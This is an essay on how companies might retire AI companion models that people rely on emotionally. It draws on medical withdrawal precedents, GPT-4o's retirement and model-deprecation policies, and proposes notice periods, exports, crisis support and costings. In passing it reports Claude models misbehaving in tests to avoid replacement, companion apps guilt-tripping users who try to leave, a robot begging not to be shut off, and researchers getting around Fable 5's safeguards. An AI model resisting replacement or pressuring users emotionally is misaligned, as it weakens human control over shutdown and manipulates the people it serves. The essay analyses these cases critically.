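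This is reassuring about ordinary users but is weak evidence about reliant ones. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. All had agreed to stop using it in return for $40 a week, and they knew they would get it back. Someone devoted to a companion might well refuse that offer. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten heavy users in South Korea who worked without language models for four days. They were frustrated and put off tasks, though some felt their work was their own again. This study did not examine emotional reliance either.

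One trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did use a companion app, assigning people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But people who open Replika at a researcher's request are unlike teenagers who confide in a character every night. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes teenagers who tried to quit Character.AI and described emptiness, mourning and guilt, including one who wrote, "I feel like I abandoned them."

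Stopping gradually is not always better, even with a drug that causes physical dependence. In a 2016 trial in England, Lindson-Hawley and colleagues randomly assigned 697 smokers either to stop on a set day or to cut down by 75% over the two weeks before it. Both groups had support from nurses and used nicotine replacement before and after the quit day. Four weeks after the quit day, 49% of the abrupt group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 39% of the gradual group. After six months, the figures were 22% and 15.5%. Abrupt quitting worked better even for smokers who would have preferred to cut down.

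The evidence on quitting smoking is less clear-cut. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gradual versus abrupt smoking cessation* (Tan, Zhao and Chen, 2019) pooled three trials with 1,607 smokers and found that gradual quitting succeeded about 23% less often than abrupt quitting. But *Potential Explanations for Conflicting Findings on Abrupt Versus Gradual Smoking Cessation* reports that a Cochrane review of 22 trials found similar long-term results for both methods.

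The English trial also tested something different from a retirement. Both groups kept receiving nicotine, so it compared ways of giving up cigarettes rather than nicotine. It counted people as successes if they stayed off cigarettes, but when a company retires a model, everybody stops on the company's date. What matters then is how they feel and cope afterwards, which a quit rate does not measure. The trial is still a good reason not to assume that cutting down is kinder. A teenager whose daily limit keeps shrinking may feel the same loss several times.

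We think notice carries over from medicine better than tapering does. Full access until a known date gives reliant users time to save records, find other company and say goodbye. Notice can also cause distress. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and reported sadness rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some of the distress may just come earlier than it otherwise would, while the user still has the companion to talk to.

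### Who looks after the user

A doctor who takes a patient off a drug can suggest another and see the patient again in a month. British doctors could phase out co-proxamol because they knew from their own prescriptions who was taking it. Someone who confides in a chatbot usually has nobody in a doctor's position. Their friends may not know how much they use it, and the company could find out but does not owe them the care a doctor owes a patient.

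The company also holds the user's chat history. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, describes how companies control access, memory and stored data. Some users respond by becoming "archivists, memory managers, and sometimes engineers" of their companions. A patient does not have to copy out her medical history before her doctor retires, but Yezi had to pay someone to export her 35,000 messages from a Chinese app. The company has every word the user typed, so in one respect it knows more than any doctor, but medical confidentiality does not protect those words. Under its first sale contract, Character.AI would have passed them to a buyer without asking users again.

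This difference is not absolute. Some doctors dropped their American opioid patients, and Ross Doerr's doctors could not find out whether it was safe to scan him. Some chatbot users also have a clinician. The #keep4o community, which campaigns for GPT-4o, reports that 47% of the users it surveyed said their therapists saw the model as a positive clinical aid. A campaign's own survey can't show how common this is, but a therapist who knows about the chatbot can help a client prepare for losing it if the client learns the retirement date early enough.

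### What a company can bring back

A company that keeps a model's weights can correct a mistaken retirement far more easily than a surgeon can correct the mistaken removal of an implant. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in two days, while Rita Leggett never got her implant back. A company that still has the weights also can't truthfully tell users that the model is beyond recovery.

A restored model may still differ from the one people lost, because companies keep updating models while people use them. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the newest fixed version of GPT-4o available to developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI removed the later version, which ChatGPT users had known, from the developer interface in February 2026. Anyone who rebuilt a companion there after that was talking to an older model than the one they had lost. OpenAI may have kept the later version's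 weights, but that helps users only if the company runs them.

Wu used a language model to classify 57,419 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch. A low figure is unsurprising because people who post under that hashtag want to keep the model, but it also fits what Poonsiriwong and colleagues found about users who think a change is reversible.

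### A product that can talk about its own removal

A drug leaflet gives every patient the same facts, but a chatbot can discuss its retirement with each user at any hour, in a voice that user trusts. It could give the date, explain how to save the conversations and suggest people to call. For someone who has told nobody about the companion, this might be the only help they get.

The company can also use the model's voice for its own purposes. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which Wu counts among the public gestures that added to the controversy. The Daily Dot reported that, before the final retirement, a Reddit user shared a screenshot of what they said were GPT-4o's instructions to reassure distressed users and present the change as "positive, safe, and beneficial". Nobody has confirmed that the screenshot was genuine. If it was, people who asked their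 companion how it felt about being retired got a corporate message that sounded like a friend talking. We would object to that even if every word were true, because users had no way to tell who had written it.

A chatbot can also make leaving harder. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes research in which companion apps commonly responded to goodbyes by trying to make users feel guilty or hinting that they could not leave. It cites an experiment in which a small robot begged some participants not to turn it off. They left it on more often than participants whose robot did not object, and many said they did so out of compassion.

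A cold farewell can also leave people feeling worse. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Of those who had talked to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Ordinary warmth therefore seems safe in a last conversation, as long as the model does not plead for its survival or promote its successor.

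### Reliance as an obstacle to withdrawing a dangerous model

Suppose a company discovers that one of its models feeds the delusions of one user in 10,000. The users harmed are scattered, and some of them like the model, while those it comforts are far more numerous and can organize. If the company removes the model, it loses subscribers and faces a public campaign, so the more people rely on the model, the more the company is tempted to adjust it and wait.

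*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* calls this the "empathic shutdown problem". AI safety researchers have long asked whether an advanced system would let people turn it off. The empathic problem is whether people who have bonded with a system would be willing to turn it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. They may be unwilling even if the system has no plan to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, simply through the attachment it creates.

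GPT-4o is a real but mild example. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu recounts that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Yet after the protests of August 2025, OpenAI kept the model available to subscribers for another six months. Reliance did not protect it permanently, and OpenAI retired it on the planned date in February 2026 despite thousands of messages. ByteDance and Alibaba also shut down their users' companions and did not reverse their decisions.

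One reply is that careful transitions would make such withdrawals easier. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, accepts that attachment shortens the time in which a company can safely change a model, and recommends gradual rollouts and a short period in which both models are available. Naito's evidence is 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o's removal. Of these, 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment. The posts show that feelings were strong and may differ between countries, but Naito did not test whether an overlap would have calmed them.

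The medical cases give the reply some support. When Anne Begg objected to the loss of co-proxamol, the health minister could point to named-patient supply, and the phase-out went ahead. Glaxo had refused any restricted program for alosetron, and the campaign that followed brought the drug back. But the FDA removed propoxyphene overnight, with no exceptions, and the decision held. So a withdrawal can last without a careful transition, though a transition takes away the protesters' best argument, that nobody thought about them. We find the reply convincing when the danger is modest or slow, but less so when a model is encouraging people to kill themselves, because every week it stays available during a transition leaves some of them exposed to it.

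### Objections to the comparison

Many users resent being compared to patients. The #keep4o community calls it insulting and dangerous to describe their support as "addiction" or "delusion". People grieve for friends, pets and houses without being treated as patients, and Do and colleagues found that users' distress rose only modestly on average after companies changed their companions. The users are right to object to diagnosis. Where named-patient supply worked, it did so because a doctor certified that nothing else would help. A chatbot company that copied it would have to ask users to prove they were unwell before they could keep a companion. Some would refuse, as the Chinese protesters refused to admit emotional reliance, and others might exaggerate.

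But most of what went wrong in the medical cases had nothing to do with diagnosis. Leggett's grief was a normal response to her loss, but for two years nobody asked how she was. Advance notice and usable records help both people who are grieving and people who are inconvenienced, without requiring them to say which they are.

AI companies are free to stop selling a product, and so are drug companies, but British law still made Essential Pharma give six months' notice, and Britain's competition authority held it to five more years of supply. OpenAI already gives some customers time to adjust. Under its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, workplaces and universities can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they finish projects. It is hard to see why an unfinished project justifies a transition and a two-year companionship does not. Cost is a fair reason to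 keep the period short, and it may prevent a company as short of money as Character.AI from running anything for long, but a warning costs very little.

The objection we find hardest is that continued access prolongs harm. A faster ban on co-proxamol would have saved some of the people who died during its phase-out. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits over GPT-4o, which raise the same worry about making an exception to retirement for the model's devoted users.

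An exception for existing users made sense for alosetron because the main danger came early in treatment. With chatbots, the main danger may come later. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the AI more over a month while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm version was also used for emotional conversations and the cold one for politics. Four weeks is too short to show what happens after two years, but these results don't suggest that long-standing users are safer.

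Ending access suddenly can also lead people to something worse, as happened with the old OxyContin. A user cut off from one chatbot can find another with fewer safeguards the same evening. If a model is injuring people, we would accept that risk and end access quickly. The company could still explain its decision, hand over the records and direct people to human help without keeping the model running.

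## Steps for retiring a model that people rely on emotionally

A company that retires a model because it has a better one or wants to save money can usually choose the date and prepare for months. It could work through the eleven steps in the table, each of which has a precedent in medicine. No company seems to have followed all of them, and nobody has tested the sequence on chatbot users, so the last column shows which steps rest on evidence and which on our judgment.

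| Step | Sign that it is going wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure reliance | The company knows only what its average user does | Evidence that reliance is concentrated in a few people; judgment on how to find them |
| 2. Choose repair, restriction or removal | Reports of harm continue after each repair | Judgment |
| 3. Close the model to new users | The number of heavy users keeps growing | Judgment |
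| 4. Give notice | Users learn the date from the news, or after it has passed | Some evidence |
| 5. Fix an end date or step access down | The date keeps moving, or users open second accounts to get round a limit | Judgment; the evidence on tapering conflicts |
| 6. Offer a replacement and an export | Users copy out their messages one at a time | Some evidence |
| 7. Allow time-limited exceptions | Nobody can get one, or none of them ever ends | Judgment |
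| 8. Provide crisis support | People who write about suicide get only an automatic reply | Judgment |
| 9. Secure the money in advance | The company's creditors can claim it | Judgment |
| 10. Keep the weights | Nobody has checked that the stored copy still runs | Evidence from the return of GPT-4o |
| 11. Follow up and publish the results | The company counts only complaints and cancellations | Judgment |

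### Deciding what to do with the model

Unlike the doctors who phased out co-proxamol, a chatbot company has no prescribing records to show who relies on its product. It can search conversations for signs of attachment or ask users in a survey. A search covers every user, but it intrudes on privacy and misses people who keep their feelings to themselves. A survey misses those who don't answer. We would use both, and count everyone who has talked to the model in the past three months, not just its daily users.

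The company then has to decide whether to repair the model, restrict it or remove it, much as the FDA and alosetron's maker had to weigh restricting the drug against withdrawing it. A repair suits a narrow fault, such as bad advice on one subject. If the fault affects the model's whole manner, as constant flattery does, a successful repair will also change the companion users rely on. Replika's users lost something they valued in February 2023 even though the app stayed open, so a company planning a major repair should give the same notice as it would for a retirement.

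If the company decides to remove the model, it should stop accepting new users on the day it announces the decision, as the British committee did when it told doctors not to start anyone on co-proxamol. Otherwise the number of people facing the loss will grow during the notice period. We would let existing users continue with the companions they have but not create new ones.

### How much notice to give

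American law requires companies to give six months' notice before they stop making certain drugs. The rule, in the U.S. Code's *Discontinuance or interruption in the production of life-saving drugs*, covers most prescription drugs that sustain life or treat a debilitating disease. The manufacturer must give the government its reasons, and the government passes the information to organizations of doctors and patients. A manufacturer that can't give six months' notice must give as much as it can, and the FDA requires it no later than five business days after production stops. The section's mild penalty for ignoring the rule is a letter to the company, which the government publishes within 45 days along with any reply.

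Some evidence suggests that this kind of notice helps. FDAnews reports that early warnings from manufacturers rose from 10 to 60 a month after the government strengthened the system in 2011. It also reports that the FDA credited the warnings with preventing more than 550 shortages in three years. This is the agency's own count, and many of the warnings may have concerned temporary interruptions. The FDA can use the six months to speed up approving or inspecting another source of the drug. No other company can start making GPT-4o, so chatbot users have less to gain from such a long notice period.

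The European Union has had a similar rule for medical devices since 10 January 2025, according to *SHORTAGE OF MEDICAL DEVICES*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, JAZMP. *Article 10a MDR / IVDR* (2025), from the trade associations AESGP, COCIR and MedTech Europe, reproduces the rule, which is Article 10a of the EU device regulation. If a manufacturer expects to stop supplying a device and can foresee a risk of serious harm to patients, it must normally give six months' notice to the national regulator and to the distributors, hospitals and clinicians it supplies directly. It doesn't have to tell patients. Manufacturers judge for themselves whether serious harm is likely, according to *Interruptions or discontinuations of medical device or IVD supply*, guidance from the Irish regulator, HPRA. The article refers only to the supply of devices, so it is unclear whether it would cover repairs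 and advice for someone who already has an implant.

Both rules rely on doctors and hospitals to pass the warning on, and a chatbot user usually has nobody in that position. The American doctrine of patient abandonment is a better guide because the doctor must warn the patient directly. StatPearls, a medical reference work, defines abandonment as ending the relationship without giving the patient enough notice to find other care. A doctor may stop treating someone for many reasons, including retirement, but should write to the patient, continue treatment and prescriptions for about 30 days, suggest other doctors and offer to transfer the records. Patients may need up to 90 days if no other doctor is within reasonable driving distance. According to the malpractice insurer NORCAL Group, liability for abandonment nearly always results from giving too little notice, and seldom from having a bad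 reason for ending the relationship.

We would give chatbot users at least 90 days' notice. Someone with few people to confide in is in much the same position as a rural patient with no other doctor nearby. The company should email each user and show the same message in the app, with the end date, the reason and instructions for saving conversations. Longer notice would give people more time to prepare but would also prolong their exposure to any harm the model causes.

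Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before any publicly released model is retired, four times what individual users of GPT-4o got. Developers got about six months' notice before Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 were retired, but only 60 to 62 days for each retirement announced since December 2025. Anthropic emails developers who use the model through Anthropic's own interface. The page doesn't promise an email to people who talk to the model in the chat app, who are more likely to rely on it emotionally.

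Recent American laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate how a service behaves while it is running. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington enacted such laws in 2026. Most of the year's legislation requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and some of it bars chatbots from simulating romance with children. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, group the bills' contents into six areas, none of which is closing a service. Article 20 of the Chinese measures requires notice of closure but sets no minimum notice period.

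A legislature could adapt the drug rule by requiring 90 days' notice from any large companion service, but it would have to define such a service carefully. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes a companion chatbot as a system designed to simulate an ongoing human-like relationship. A rule that used this definition might not cover GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered as a general assistant.

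### Making the ending clear

A psychiatrist can slow an antidepressant taper for a patient who struggles, but a company that gradually cuts everyone's access to a model can't easily adjust the pace for each person. We would therefore keep full access until a fixed date and let people who want to cut down set their own limits.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* is the most detailed study of how people experience these endings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to pick out 86,551 Reddit posts that might describe the loss or end of an AI companion. In a test on 500 random posts, the model found 41 of the 50 relevant ones and wrongly selected 27 others. The researchers then read about 800 posts closely, in several rounds, until new rounds added nothing to their categories.

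Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. Those who blamed the company for a change tended to believe that the real companion was still there, trapped behind the new filters, and tried to rescue it. One person kept loading archived conversations into the system, only for the companion to "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Users who thought the companion itself had changed for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure. One of them had made rules against sending "one last message" and against looking for a replacement character.

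The contrast is less clear than this suggests. The study's summary of seven common patterns lists repeated attempts at repair in all seven, including those where users had chosen the ending or believed it was permanent. People who chose to leave a companion may also have been readier to let go, in which case the choice did not produce the sense of closure. The researchers saw only individual posts and couldn't follow anyone from the loss to the recovery.

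They combined their findings with theories of grief and motivation to propose four design principles:

- **Closure, not ambiguous loss.** The company makes the ending explicit, and users can end the relationship on their own terms.
- **Restoration, not rumination.** The service leaves room for mourning but also turns the user's attention to what comes next.
- **Practice, not artificial intimacy.** The service marks role-play clearly as fiction and uses it to rehearse conversations with people.
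- **Relatedness, not dependency.** The companion encourages the user to contact friends and family.

Their sample screens show the companion as a cloud, because people expect clouds to disperse. On one screen, the companion suggests ending the relationship. Nobody has yet tested these designs on users.

The closure principle is the most useful for a retirement, because a company can follow it by naming the date and saying whether the model might come back. The principles about practice and relatedness affect how a company builds a companion, so they would come too late for someone who has already talked to it every night for two years. They also assume that the user has people to turn to. The researchers accept that some users don't, and that for some the companion had been the only safe place to explore their gender or sexuality.

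### Replacement, exceptions and crisis support

The letter that announced the end of co-proxamol came with a list of other drugs to try, in order. A chatbot company can offer its newer model alongside the old one during the notice period, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues also recommend, so that users can compare the two. Users also need to be able to export their conversations, instructions and stored memories in a format that other software can read. Do and colleagues linked this kind of practical help to a smaller rise in signs of loneliness.

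We would let each user decide whether to move their companion to the new model, instead of moving it automatically, because some people would welcome the new version and others would feel that a stranger had taken their companion's name. An export can prolong the attempts at rescue that the Reddit posts describe, but we would still provide one, with a plain warning that the character will not sound the same on another model.

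Exceptions should work like named-patient supply, but without needing a doctor's approval. Any existing user could ask once for three more months, without proving that they were ill. The company should refuse exceptions if it is retiring the model for safety reasons. It also has to keep to the final date, or the exceptions may run for years, as they did with co-proxamol.

The closest medical model for crisis support is the Opioid Rapid Response Program, in which state officials put staff on standby before a prescriber loses the right to prescribe. California already requires companion services to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to refer them to crisis lines, as described in a California Assembly analysis of a later bill. A company can meet part of this duty with automatic messages. When a model is retired, we would also provide trained people, because someone who has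 just lost a chatbot may not want to discuss the loss with another one.

A doctor must resolve or stabilize an acute condition before dismissing a patient, and NORCAL Group advises against dismissing a woman in labor, who cannot look for another doctor. A company should likewise avoid cutting off a user who is writing about suicide on the model's last evening. It could extend that person's access for a few days while a staff member helps them reach someone nearby. If the old model is making the person worse, the company should move the conversation to a safer model at once.

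### Reserving money and keeping the weights

To avoid an unfunded promise like Second Sight's, an AI company could put money in escrow with an independent holder, who releases it if the service closes. It could instead buy a bond, under which a guarantor pays if the company can't, or insurance against the cost of closing. Escrow ties up cash that a young company needs, while a bond or an insurance policy costs less at the start. But a guarantor or insurer will charge a struggling company more or turn it away, and it is unclear whether any insurer would cover a companion app. We would choose escrow for a small company and also name in advance another firm that could run the service during the notice period, in case all the company's engineers have left.

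Keeping a retired model's weights is cheaper than keeping the model running, and it leaves the retirement reversible, unlike the removal of Rita Leggett's implant. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences, without promising to act on them.

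Anthropic gave several reasons for its commitments: some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and some Claude models had misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also thinks models might have interests of their own, though this is speculative. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers included a request for more help for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic then published a trial support page for them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitments for going further than any other laboratory had, but wanted people to have a way to keep using the old models.

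Anthropic did part of this for Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat app, and to developers who asked for it. The company also began publishing essays by the model. This is more generous than any exception OpenAI made for individual users of GPT-4o. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it runs. It has since ended developers' access to several other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

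A promise that holds only while the company exists has the same weakness Ross Doerr saw in lifetime support for his implant. An escrow holder could keep a copy of the weights as well as the money, though each extra copy increases the risk of theft. For a sufficiently dangerous model, that risk may be a good reason to delete the weights.

Talk of a possible return can also keep devoted users waiting and make closure harder. We would tell them that the company has stored the model and has no plan to bring it back. If the company wants to leave the question open, it should give a date for its decision.

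### Finding out what happened

Doctors learned little from the antidepressants that left the market, because nobody seems to have followed up with the patients. Before retiring a model, an AI company could ask users for permission to survey them several times afterwards. The surveys should cover sleep, work and contact with other people, as well as the chatbot. They should also include people who have closed their accounts, because some of them may be the worst affected.

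To learn whether the retirement itself caused any distress, the company needs a comparison group. It could end access for two randomly chosen groups four weeks apart. If the first group did worse than the second during those four weeks, the loss of the model would be the likely reason. Some people in the first group would resent that others still had access, which could exaggerate the difference. We still think the comparison is worth doing, because a company with several models to retire could use the result to improve the next retirement. Independent researchers should analyze the data, and the company should agree beforehand to publish whatever they find.

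### A model with one million weekly users

Suppose a company wants to retire a model with one million weekly users because it has a better one, and has no evidence that the old model is dangerous. At OpenAI's published rate of heightened attachment, 0.15%, 1,500 of those users would need individual contact. But OpenAI's figure covered all ChatGPT users, and people who keep choosing an old model after newer ones appear may be far more attached to it. The company should therefore also plan for ten times the rate, or 15,000 people, though the factor of ten is our guess.

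Finding these people is harder than estimating how many there are. If a detector as accurate as the one imagined earlier flags 1,500 people in a million, about 1,000 of those flagged are not reliant on the model, and about 125 reliant people have been missed. The company should therefore offer every user a conversation with a member of staff, and use the detector only to decide whom to ask again. The message shouldn't suggest that the company has diagnosed anyone.

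All the dates in this schedule are Tuesdays, so that staff are at work in the days after each one.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2027 | Begins measuring reliance, reserves the money and tests the export tool |
| 2 February | Announces the retirement, closes the model to new users, opens exports, offers both models side by side and starts crisis cover |
| 2 March | Contacts the 1,500 to 15,000 people again and offers a conversation with a member of staff |
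| 6 April | Reminds everyone and invites requests for exceptions |
| 4 May | Ends ordinary access, 13 weeks after the announcement |
| 18 May | Sends the first follow-up survey |
| 3 August | Ends the exceptions and sends the second survey |
| 2 November | Sends the third survey |
| December | Publishes the results |

The costs below use invented prices, because companies rarely publish what a single model costs to run.

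| Cost | 1,500 people | 15,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model from announcement to end date, at $1 per user a month | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Servers for three months of exceptions, at $50,000 a month | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Half an hour of staff time for one in five of those contacted, at $50 an hour | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| Crisis staff day and night for 13 weeks (one person or three), at $50 an hour | $109,200 | $327,600 |
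| Building and testing the export tool | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Three surveys of 2,000 people, at $20 per response | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $3,536,700 | $3,822,600 |

Preparing for ten times as many reliant users adds only about 8% to the total cost, so the company would save little by assuming the lower number. The main cost is running the model for 13 weeks. The extra expense is smaller than that, because most of these users would otherwise be talking to the new model, which also costs money to run. To cover everything in advance, the company would have to reserve about $3.80 per weekly user. A profitable company could probably afford this, but one already losing money on every user would find it much harder and might have to settle for a shorter notice period.

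### If the model has to go at once

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours. It had released them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos was for selected cybersecurity partners and had fewer. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

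Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told users the same day that the company was disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic apologized, disputed the reason for the order and assured users that its other models would keep running. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

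Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department had used export-control powers it had never before applied to an AI model itself. A customer sued to overturn the order. The government had not made the order public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) pointed out. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary confirmed this. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after its removal. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, Fable's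 users get a notice and an answer from an older model.

These events show how quickly a company can remove a model, explain why and bring it back after a repair. They reveal little about grief, because nobody had used either model for more than three days. If the same order had covered a companion people had talked to for two years, the company would have needed to do more. The FDA's same-day withdrawal of propoxyphene is the nearest medical precedent, and the agency at least asked doctors to contact their patients. We suggest this shorter sequence for emergencies:

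1. Stop access to the dangerous model, keep the others running, and pass any conversation with a person in crisis to a safer model or a member of staff.
2. Tell every user the same day what has happened and why, in the company's name and not in the companion's voice.
3. Show local crisis contacts in the app and put trained staff on duty.
4. Let users export their records within a week, and keep the weights unless storing them is itself dangerous.
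5. Name the date of the next announcement, and keep to it even if there is nothing new to report.
6. Survey users afterwards, as in a planned retirement.

A company can do this only if it has built the export tool and arranged the crisis staff before any emergency. It can also easily forget to tell users when the next announcement will come. On 12 June Anthropic told users that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, which was true but gave them no date for a decision. A programmer could use another model in the meantime, but someone missing a companion might have spent those 19 days checking whether it was back.
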